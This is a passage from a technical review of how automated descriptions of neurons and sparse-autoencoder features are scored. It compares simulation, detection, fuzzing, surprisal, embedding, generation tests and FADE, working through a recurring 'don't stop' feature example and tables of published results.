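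The risk grows when the same model writes the explanations and simulates from them, as GPT-4 did in the OpenAI project. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that an explainer might misunderstand a concept, or use a kind of code that people can't read, and still get a high score from a simulator that reads it the same way. They recommend using different models. The OpenAI team also worried about codes, and checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. In prompt experiments by Lee and colleagues, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, simulation and five human raters also agreed on the two best of five prompt formats and on the worst, which was OpenAI's original.

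### Simulators trained for the task

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce replaced the prompted simulator with one trained for the task. They wanted to describe all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and prompting a large model to simulate activations for several candidate descriptions per neuron would have been too slow.

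One simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to read a description and a text and output an activation from 0 to 10 at every token. Training it requires accurate descriptions, which can't be found without a simulator, so the training had two stages. A first simulator was trained on randomly chosen descriptions paired with real activations. It then ranked candidate descriptions for a new set of neurons, and the final simulator was trained on the highest-ranked ones.

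Choi and colleagues improved the explainer in a similar way. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned the explainer on the description with the highest simulation score for each neuron. For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and they used the simulator to pick one. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

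The trained simulator can sharply separate descriptions of the same neuron. For example, one neuron in the last layer activates on fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". A description that listed these fragments scored 0.86. One about capital letters, "especially 'A', 'B'", scored 0.28, and one about "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. We would expect this pattern for a vague description, based on the token-level version of the running example.

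Choi and colleagues then compared their descriptions with those of a human expert on 100 neurons:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The descriptions in the two rows are the same, so the choice of simulator changed the scores by more than 0.2, several times the gap between human and automatic descriptions. The automatic descriptions scored higher under both simulators, which is some evidence that the result isn't an artifact of training the explainer and simulator together. But the automatic system chose the best of 25 attempts, while the human made about three per neuron, so the comparison partly reflects the number of attempts.

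Choosing the best of many descriptions can also overfit, because with enough candidates, one will suit the particular test texts or the quirks of the simulator. Choi and colleagues checked for overfitting to the texts by scoring the chosen descriptions on new ones, where the average score was only 0.04 lower. They also acknowledge the risk of overfitting to the simulator, which is more worrying. A fine-tuned simulator can learn associations between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't make, and the explainer can then learn to use that wording. Testing on new texts doesn't reveal this problem, because the same simulator scores them.

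Choi and colleagues used a test sample of 20 top-activating sequences and 5 random ones. They included the random ones to penalize broad descriptions, but 80% of the sample was top-activating, so it favored B. As a result, pilot users of their tool later found that some neurons labeled as being about the Bible activated on unrelated text, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a metric based on precision.

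### Describing only the strongest activations

The running example has so far used a random half of the activating sequences, but top-and-random sampling uses the strongest. Suppose "stop" activates the feature at a strength of 10 in the 60 sequences where it follows "don't", and at a strength of 3 in the 40 where it follows "won't". The 50 strongest sequences then all contain "don't". Description C, which is too narrow because it leaves out "won't", gets a perfect score on them, the same as A. Description B, which is too broad, still scores about 0.97.

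Explainers tend to write narrow descriptions when they see only the examples with the strongest activations, and a test on only those examples will confirm such descriptions. Paulo and colleagues criticize the standard practice for this reason. When they tested such explanations on the whole range of activations, accuracy fell steeply for weaker activations.

Testing on all 10,000 sequences does not fully solve the problem. With strengths of 10 and 3, the correlation on the full data is 0.97 for C, the narrow description, and only 0.90 for A, the exact one. A does not specify that "won't" produces a weaker activation, so a simulator given A predicts the same value for both phrases. This error lowers the correlation more than ignoring "won't" entirely, as C does. An explainer trained to maximize correlation could therefore learn to leave out anything that activates a unit weakly.

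How much this matters depends on whether weak activations affect the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by removing one neuron at a time and measuring the change in accuracy and loss. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron activated strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals, but earlier methods had described only the snow.

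Their solution is to put the strengths into the explanation. A linear explanation is a short list of concepts with weights, such as 3 × "dog" + 1 × "pet", and the predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = Σ wᵢ · P(cᵢ | x),

where wᵢ is the weight of concept cᵢ and P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that the concept is present. The simulator is SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, which they calibrated against human labels. In the running example, 10 × "stop after don't" + 3 × "stop after won't" would restore the perfect score.

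SigLIP processes each image once and can reuse the result for every new explanation, so simulation takes little enough compute to run on a whole test set of 10,000 images, without oversampling strong activations. On ResNet-50, linear explanations averaged a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) and *LINE* (2026) use this form of simulation for image models. For language models, *NeuronScope* scores its explanations by correlation on held-out data.

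Some of the advantage of linear explanations comes from their length, since they can contain up to ten weighted concepts and the earlier methods produced one. Simulation scores don't penalize length, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* objects that an explainer can raise the score of a unit with five unrelated meanings by listing all five. Such a list may be accurate, but a high score is then not evidence that the unit represents a single concept, though many researchers have used it that way.

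## Detection and fuzzing, which test telling activating text from other text

A simulator has to predict a number for every token, which takes a lot of compute, and most of it is wasted when the feature is nearly always at zero. Paulo and colleagues give the scorer the easier job of reading a description and some texts, then answering yes or no for each text. Their two main methods, detection and fuzzing, differ in the question the scorer answers. In both, the score depends heavily on the texts for which the right answer is no.

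### Explanations as yes-or-no classifiers

Statisticians often treat data with many zeros as a mixture of two processes, one that determines whether a value is zero and one that determines its size when it isn't. Paulo and colleagues apply this idea to SAE features. If a description correctly identifies when a feature is on, a predictor could output the feature's average nonzero activation on those inputs and zero everywhere else. Paulo and colleagues expect this to capture most of the variance because the features are so sparse.

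The exact share is easy to work out. If the feature is active on a share γ of inputs, and its activation there has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a perfect on-off predictor captures

(1 − γ)μ² / ((1 − γ)μ² + σ²)

of the variance. For small γ this is close to μ² / (μ² + σ²), which doesn't depend on γ at all. So rarity isn't what makes the share large. What matters is how much the nonzero activations vary relative to their average. For the "don't stop" feature, with a strength of 10 after "don't" and 3 after "won't", the share is 0.81. For a feature whose nonzero activations vary as much as their average (σ = μ), it would be only about half.

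Ignoring strength can therefore produce misleading scores for some features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested this on its 80 artificial features by measuring how often a method scored the correct explanation above the same explanation with "strongly" and "moderately" swapped, with half credit for ties. The paper's own method, which takes strength into account, beat yes-or-no detection by 0.42 and an adapted form of fuzzing by 0.76. Since no method can exceed 1, fuzzing got at most 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. These features were built to expose this weakness, so the result is little evidence of how often it matters in real models.

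### Detection

In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues give it a few worked examples, then the description and five shuffled passages at a time. It returns a list of ones and zeros. Their test set has 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) because the two groups are the same size.

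The table gives the balanced accuracy of the four descriptions of the "don't stop" feature, assuming a scorer that applies each one perfectly. The random negatives are ordinary non-activating sequences. The last column uses hard negatives, which are non-activating texts chosen because they resemble the activating ones. Here, each contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

| Description | Recall | Specificity, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, hard negatives |
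|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact): "stop after don't or won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (broad): "the word stop" | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C (narrow): "stop after don't" | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D (vague): "common words in everyday writing" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

B scores almost as well as A and far better than C with random negatives, but no better than guessing with hard negatives, even though the descriptions and the feature are the same. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a random passage is unlikely to contain the feature's token at all, so random negatives cannot show whether the feature responds to the token everywhere or only in a certain context. As Gao and colleagues warned, this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

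The mix doesn't have to be all hard negatives. B falls below C once more than 40% of the negatives contain "stop".

D's score of 0.60 reflects its quality fairly well, though it is still above chance. Plain accuracy would have given D a higher score in the first version of detection, which EleutherAI described in 2024, because that version had 50 activating passages and only 20 non-activating ones. On this mix, D's plain accuracy is 0.77, and a description that covered every text would get 0.71. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy for this reason, which lowers the two scores to 0.60 and 0.50.

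The distinction matters because researchers use detection scores as a filter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of which features reappear when an SAE is retrained, defines the detection score as plain accuracy and analyzes the words in explanations only for features that score above 0.7. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) train an embedding model only on features that score above 0.7 on both detection and fuzzing. B would pass either filter if the negatives were random.

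Detection also doesn't check which token activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues call it more "forgiving" than simulation, since a description can get a perfect score by naming the right kind of passage. If a feature activated only on the word "goalkeeper", and most passages with that word were about football, the explanation "text about football" would score well on detection against random negatives. To prevent this, the judging prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* withholds credit from explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence.

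### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, unlike detection, tests a description against individual tokens. The scorer sees passages in which some tokens are marked and decides whether every marked token fits the description. EleutherAI built its original test from activating passages alone. It took seven passages from each tenth of the activation range, marked the activating tokens in five, and marked randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other two. The number of incorrectly marked tokens matched the average number of correctly marked ones.

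Fuzzing tests which tokens activate the feature, but it doesn't catch B's error because marks placed at random will almost never land on a "stop" that leaves the feature inactive. B matches every correctly marked "stop" and doesn't match marks on "the" or "music", so it scores 1, the same as A. C scores 0.80 again because it doesn't match the marked "stop" in "won't stop".

D scores higher on fuzzing than on detection. If it covers "stop" and half of all other tokens, as in the simulation example, it fits half of the wrong marks and scores 0.75. If a feature activates on three tokens per passage, so that each passage has three marks, an equally vague description scores 0.94. This is because all three marked tokens have to fit, and the chance that three random tokens are all "common words" is one in eight.

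The wrong marks would penalize B only if they included a "stop" on which the feature stays at zero. EleutherAI proposed making better wrong examples by replacing an activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, or by using a language model to rewrite the context around the token. Its scorer, Llama 3 70b, "utterly fails" to recognize the existing wrong examples, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Random marks can also be too easy to recognize without using the explanation. Chen found that in one version of the data, a rule that only counts the marks outscored the language models.

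Running both tests can reveal that a description is too broad when the token is common. If a feature activates on "the" only in some special context, the description "the word the" would get nearly full marks on fuzzing. It would score about 0.5 on detection, because most passages contain "the". Paulo and colleagues found a real feature like this, whose description was about verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognize a marked "is" but picked the wrong passages when nothing was marked. With a rarer word such as "stop", the two scores are nearly the same, so comparing them would not reveal that the description is too broad.

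Fuzzing is also easier than simulation in one respect, because the marks suggest where to look. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The description doesn't specify which parts of a link activate the feature, so the simulator had to work that out, while the fuzzing scorer only had to notice whether the marks were on a link.

### Surprisal and embedding similarity

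The other two methods don't ask the scorer a question. Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much the description helps it predict a passage. For a passage x and description z, the information value is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃),

where p is the probability that the model gives the passage and z̃ is a fixed dummy description, "Various unrelated sentences". Paulo and colleagues compute this value for activating and non-activating passages, and the score is its AUC for telling the two apart.

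Suppose the description "stop after don't or won't" raises the probability of "stop" at the right place from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. This adds log 20, or about 3, to the passage's information value. But the total covers every token, and small changes on the other 30 or so could hide a gain of this size. Surprisal should therefore work better for descriptions of a topic or style, which make many tokens more likely, than for descriptions of a single word. It should also give D a low score, because D is close in meaning to the dummy description and so adds little information about any passage.

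Embedding scoring treats the task as a search problem, with the description as the query. An embedding model with 400 million parameters turns the description and each passage into vectors, and the score is the AUC of their cosine similarity. A model with 7 billion parameters didn't do significantly better. The method misses anything that has little effect on a passage's overall meaning. One feature activates on "plus" in phrases like "plus installation and construction costs". Its description, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a passage about construction costs isn't similar in meaning to a sentence about conjunctions. Another feature's long description, about words for direction, movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages did mention motion, but the simulator predicted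 activation on the wrong words.

### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70b, using 100 passages per feature, costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. The cheaper variant of simulation costs $3,600, and embedding costs about $50. Detection and fuzzing scores depend less on the scorer than simulation scores do. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with both Llama 70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.70 with Llama 8b.

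They then scored the same 800 explanations with all five methods and computed the rank correlations:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation, which test explanations on tokens, agree well with each other. So do embedding, surprisal and detection, which test them on whole passages. The correlation between surprisal and embedding is the highest in the table. On average, simulation agrees less with the other methods than surprisal does, although Paulo and colleagues describe surprisal as the method that agrees least. Fuzzing tracks human ratings best. In later work on other features, Paulo and Belrose found correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 between fuzzing and detection, depending on the model.

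If two of these methods both use random negatives, their agreement is weak evidence that a description is right. B would do well on all five.

### Finding hard negatives

There are several ways to find hard negatives.

One source of harder negatives is other features of the same SAE. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction, and features with similar directions often respond to similar text. EleutherAI took the ten features nearest to the one being tested and used their ten strongest examples as the negatives. Balanced accuracy dropped from over 80% to about chance, and recovered as the neighbors became more distant. This result is an upper limit on how bad the descriptions were, and they may not all have been as broad as B. Similar features often activate on the same passages, and EleutherAI hadn't removed those from the negatives. A "negative"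 might contain "don't stop", and then a judge using even A, the exact description, would get it wrong.

*Delphi*, EleutherAI's open-source library for writing and scoring explanations, can now search by meaning instead. It embeds activating and non-activating passages with a small model and picks the non-activating ones closest to the activating ones. When this option is on, the library also switches to a contrastive explainer, which receives up to 15 activating and 5 non-activating passages before writing the description. This addresses the cause of descriptions like B, because a few passages with an ordinary "stop" would show the explainer that the negation matters. The test still needs passages that the explainer wasn't given, for the same reason as with activating examples. Ma and colleagues also search for close negative sentences, and report that these falsify explanations more effectively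 and expose biases in earlier explanation methods.

The best recent measurements come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). For each feature, the paper used up to 50 activating passages, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 hard negatives, on which the tested feature was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. Requiring the tested feature to be inactive removes EleutherAI's problem. One language model wrote the descriptions and another scored them, and then they swapped roles. Across eight models, for 100 randomly chosen features of ordinary SAEs in each, the AUC with random negatives averaged 0.79 in one arrangement and 0.76 in the other. With hard negatives it was 0.68 in both. Guessing would score 0.5, so more than a third of the apparent advantage over guessing disappeared in the first arrangement and about 30% in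 the second.

Hard negatives can also change the answer to a research question. Delisle and Tan were studying massive activations, a few unusually large values that make one direction account for most of the variance in a model's activations. They trained some SAEs with that direction removed, which they call bypass, and asked whether this made the 100 features with the greatest effect on the model easier to explain. These are three of the results with Mistral as the explainer and Qwen as the scorer:

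| Model under study | Random negatives: standard SAE | Random negatives: bypass | Hard negatives: standard SAE | Hard negatives: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.631 |

With hard negatives, the improvement disappears on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B but remains on Pythia-1.4B. With the roles swapped, all three improvements remain, so the overall finding is probably sound. But a researcher who had run only the first arrangement would have reached different conclusions about GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B depending on which negatives they used. Oddly, the standard SAE's features on Qwen-2.5-7B also scored higher on the hard negatives than on the random ones, so similarity between decoder directions is evidently an imperfect guide to which texts will be confusing.

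Part of the reason is that a hard negative tests for one particular error. If the neighboring features all responded to phrases like "don't go" and "don't worry", their texts would contain "don't" but rarely "stop", so B would score nearly perfectly on them.

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) asks whether a description distinguishes its feature from others. In a published set of 722 features labeled by experts, 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". McCann proves that two features with the same description and the same pattern of activity on the test texts must get the same detection score. The proof is correct but doesn't establish much, since no description of inputs could separate two such features. The practical problem is that features with the same label usually differ on some texts,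 and random sampling rarely finds those texts.

In McCann's solution, discrimination scoring, the judge compares a text that activates only the feature being described with a text that activates only a similar feature, and repeats this for each similar feature. The score is how often the judge gives the first text the higher probability of activating, so a description that fits both features equally gets about 0.5. McCann hasn't tested this with a language model as judge, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection. The method also can't make the comparison that would best expose B if the similar feature activates on every "stop", because then no text activates the "don't stop" feature alone. A cheaper proposal divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label, but an explainer could avoid that penalty by rewording the label.

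### How the explainer's examples affect the score

The choice of examples matters on the explainer's side too. As the "buffer" and "leftovers" features showed, an explainer that sees only the strongest activations tends to write narrow descriptions, and one that sees the whole range sometimes writes descriptions that are too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features. These are the median scores:

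| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Another feature's explanation (for comparison) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Like C, descriptions based on the strongest activations ruled out non-activating text well but missed more of the weakly activating text. Showing the explainer more examples helped, up to about 40 of them, but asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, step-by-step reasoning had made the descriptions vaguer.

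Paulo and colleagues recommend sampling from the whole range of activations. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. EleutherAI pointed out that scores should rise whenever the explainer's examples come from the same distribution as the test examples, as they do here. Because the negatives were also random, covering more activating text fully raised an explanation's score, while covering other text as well barely lowered it. An explainer that saw the whole range and wrote B would beat one that saw the strongest activations and wrote C by 0.98 to 0.80 with random negatives, but would lose by 0.50 to 0.80 with hard ones. Whether wide sampling would still score higher with hard negatives is an open question. The embedding scores are already higher for the strongest activations, though they may be weak evidence.

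### Hedged descriptions and long lists

To show what typical descriptions look like, Paulo and colleagues picked four tokens in an ordinary sentence and published the descriptions of some features that were strongly active on them, without selecting for quality. Some of these are precise and others hedge heavily. In shortened form:

| Description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine third-person singular pronouns and nouns indicating female presence | 0.95 | 0.88 |
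| A pronoun that starts a quotation or dialogue | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Adjectives for expertise, such as "skilled" and "qualified" | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Various nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Verbs and related phrases for necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

So hedged descriptions don't score very well in practice. The description of proper and common nouns, which also mentions names, organizations, presentations and resources, would fit nearly any sentence, and its fuzzing score is only slightly above the 0.51 that another feature's explanation gets. Its detection score is higher, at 0.68, but a description that fit every activating passage and 64% of the random ones would get the same score. A cutoff of 0.7 would narrowly exclude it, and the description about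 sports, social groups and objects is right at the cutoff.

Lists can score much higher when their items are specific. With random negatives, adding an item to a description raises balanced accuracy whenever the item covers a larger extra share of activating text than of non-activating text. A wrong item that covers 1% of random text lowers the score by only 0.005.

Suppose an explainer fails to identify what the "don't stop" feature responds to and lists twenty guesses. One is exactly right, and the other nineteen each cover a different 1% of the non-activating sequences. The list has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.81, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.90. Description C scores only 0.80, even though every sequence it covers activates the feature. Over all 10,000 sequences, only about 5% of those the list covers would activate the feature, and its F1 would be 0.10.

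Hard negatives alone don't solve this problem, and can make it worse. If the wrong guesses are about tide tables and Dutch surnames, hardly any of the texts with "stop" will match them, and the list will score close to 1. A test set needs random negatives to catch guesses that are far from the truth, and hard negatives to catch descriptions that are close to it but too broad. Reporting recall and specificity separately also helps. *Delphi* makes this possible by printing the full counts of right and wrong answers along with each scorer's F1.

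Detection and fuzzing scores don't penalize length itself. A list of twenty correct items scores the same as one correct phrase that covers the same texts, although the phrase is far more useful to a reader. Paulo and colleagues consider shorter explanations generally more useful and plan to include length in future metrics. Until scores account for length, training an explainer on them encourages it to keep adding items, because a lucky guess can raise the score much more than a wrong one lowers it.

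## Generation tests, which write new text from the description

In a generation test, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the researcher runs them through the network. The score measures how much more strongly the unit activates on these texts than on control texts. A description that lists twenty guesses can do well on detection because few of the test texts match the wrong guesses. But if only one of the guesses is right, about 95% of the texts written for a generation test will leave the unit inactive. Generation tests do miss whatever a description leaves out.

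### Early versions for text and images

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced an early version called SASC, for "summarize and score". It works for any function f that turns a text into a number. GPT-3 reads 30 three-word phrases that produce strong responses and writes five candidate explanations. For each candidate, it then writes 20 sentences, half related to the explanation and half unrelated. The score is

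(mean of f on related sentences − mean of f on unrelated sentences) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of f over a large body of text. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

To test the method, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial functions with known explanations, such as "related to math". SASC found the right explanation 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the same explainer without the scoring step. When they added heavy noise to the responses given to the explainer, the figures fell to 68% and 46%. The score is therefore useful for choosing between candidates. They also compared SASC's explanations of units in BERT, an older language model, with explanations written by people. SASC's explanation scored higher 61% of the time, but the comparison is biased toward SASC because it had used this same score to pick the best of five candidates.

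Choosing the highest score also favors narrow descriptions. Suppose again that the "don't stop" feature activates at a strength of 10 after "don't" and 3 after "won't", and that the generator writes matching texts in their natural proportions. Description C ("stop after don't") then scores 12.6 standard deviations, while the exact description, A, scores 9.1, B ("the word stop") scores 2.3, and D ("common words in everyday writing") scores 0.1. SASC would keep C, because the weaker "won't" texts lower A's average. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes only the inputs with the largest responses.

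*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image models. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, and natural photographs serve as the control. The first of two scores, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph does. The second is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the pictures and on the photographs, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

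They checked the method on output neurons of four image classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. The correct names averaged an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49, about chance. They then compared three methods of describing hidden neurons. On one ImageNet classifier, INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT may have an advantage because it selects its descriptions by AUC.

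MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Vague descriptions like these should score badly, but Kopf and colleagues point out that image generators also have trouble drawing something as abstract as "white areas". If a neuron did respond to white areas, its correct description could score badly just because the generator had trouble drawing them.

### FADE's four measures

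*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines a generation test with two measures on natural text and one on the model's output. GPT-4o mini writes the new texts and rates the natural ones.

- **Clarity** uses generated text. The generator receives 15 requests for varied texts that fit the description, and the control is a dataset of about 5.4 million natural sentences. The score is |2·AUC − 1|, with the AUC computed as in CoSy. It is 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.
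- **Responsiveness** uses 500 natural texts, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from the rest of the range. The rater gives each text a 0 if it doesn't fit the description, a 1 if it partly fits and a 2 if it clearly fits. After dropping the 1s, the researchers compute the same |2·AUC − 1| for the 2s against the 0s.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings. The researchers rank the texts by activation, and the score is the AUPRC for picking out the texts that fit the description. It falls when the unit activates strongly on text that doesn't fit.
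- **Faithfulness** uses the model's output. The researchers multiply the unit's activation by factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues 50 natural texts. If R is the highest share of continuations that fit the description at any factor, and R₀ is the share with the unit switched off, the score is max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀). A rise from 2% to 30% would score 0.29.

The table shows the first three measures for the running example, assuming the same activation strengths of 10 and 3 and a generator and rater that follow each description perfectly.

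| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact): "stop after don't or won't" | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| B (broad): "the word stop" | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| C (narrow): "stop after don't" | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| D (vague): "common words in everyday writing" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

If the unit is either on or off, clarity is the share of generated texts that activate it minus the share of control texts that do, which is close to precision. Three quarters of the texts written for B contain an ordinary "stop" and leave the feature inactive, so B scores far below A, although detection with random negatives gave them almost the same score.

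C gets full marks although it misses 40% of the sequences that activate the feature. The generator writes text to match "stop after don't", so it never produces the cases the description omits, such as "won't stop". Those cases make up only 0.4% of the control texts. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that generated labels are always incomplete, because control texts that fit the description count as negatives, and that this leads researchers to use statistics that fail the Missing Labels Test. They recommend combining precision on generated text with recall on natural text, as Huang and colleagues had done.

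FADE's natural-text measures are meant to fill this gap, but here they also give C perfect scores. Every "don't stop" text activates the feature more strongly than any "won't stop" text, so the texts that fit C rank above all the others. If the feature activated equally strongly after both words, C's purity would drop to 0.60. Purity therefore reveals missing meanings only if they activate the unit about as strongly as the ones in the description.

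D's purity, by contrast, is high because over 80% of the rated texts fit D, so most texts at any activation level fit it too. In this example, purity is lowest, at about 0.62, for a description that fits 30% of the non-activating text, and it rises again as the description becomes vaguer. FADE assumes that the described concept is rare in natural text, and D's near-zero clarity shows that it violates this assumption.

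The three-point scale also reduces the penalty for descriptions with unclear limits. For "language related to stopping", a rater might give "halt" or "Don't give up" a 1, which would remove them from the calculation. The rater is also least reliable in the middle of the scale. GPT-4o mini agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1. Clarity penalizes descriptions with unclear limits more, because the generator has to write specific texts, many of which would not contain "stop".

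### Diagnosing a bad description

Puri and colleagues use combinations of scores to work out what is wrong:

| Scores | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but leaves out a necessary detail | "Belt", for a feature that activates on "under someone's belt" |
| High clarity and responsiveness, low purity | The unit has several meanings and the description covers one | A list of names, for a neuron that also activates on "is" and on some code |
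| Lower clarity and purity | The unit also activates on many unrelated words | A feature that activates on "each" and on general, unrelated words |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is far too broad | A feature whose description covers much more than the text that activates it |

B fits the first row. Its responsiveness and purity are high because about 72 of the 500 natural texts activate the feature and only about 13 contain a stray "stop". In a real case, a feature whose description was about the token "self" in object-oriented programming had a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81 but low clarity, and it did not activate on every "self". Low clarity can thus reveal an overly broad description even without hard negatives.

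The main experiments used about 1,000 randomly chosen units per setting. The table gives average scores for the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and for features from two SAEs trained on the same layer. Neuronpedia is a public database of features and descriptions.

| Units | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
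| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Clarity falls sharply as the SAE grows, whichever descriptions are used. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description that would still activate a feature in a small SAE fails in a large one. Their own descriptions scored higher than Neuronpedia's on clarity, responsiveness and purity, but they had used FADE to help tune their prompts.

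They conclude from the first two rows that SAE features are harder to describe precisely than neurons. The comparison may be biased against the features. A sparse feature is usually at exactly zero, so a generated text that doesn't activate it at best ties with most of the controls. A neuron's activation varies continuously, and a modest shift is enough for a good score. If its activations follow a bell curve, generated texts that raise the average by one standard deviation give a clarity of 0.52. Because clarity is an absolute value, an equal shift in the wrong direction gives the same score.

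The choice of explainer mattered more than the details of its prompt. For the smaller SAE, replacing a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, and showing the explainer 50 activating texts instead of 5 raised it from 0.56 to 0.60.

No kind of description was best on all four measures. The simplest alternative listed the ten words that a feature most promotes in the model's output and gave no information about what activates the feature. These lists had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for the main method) but the lowest clarity (0.38, against 0.57).

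### Structured descriptions

If low clarity often means that a description isn't precise enough to write from, a stricter language might help, such as the semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues. These patterns match strings, word forms and categories, and they can also make a part optional or restrict a match to a context such as politics. Descriptions in a strict language can still be wrong, though. B would be [:symbol stop:] in this notation, which is definite but still as overbroad as before.

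The patterns are more consistent than prose descriptions. When the explainer described the same feature from different samples of activating text, it produced an identical pattern 33.6% of the time. The two prose methods produced identical descriptions 12.2% and 0% of the time.

These are the average scores for an SAE with 16,000 features per layer on Gemma-2-2B. One prose method shows the explainer a number for each token, and the other marks the activating tokens in the text.

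| Description | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, from numbers | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Prose, from marked text | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Semantic regex | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

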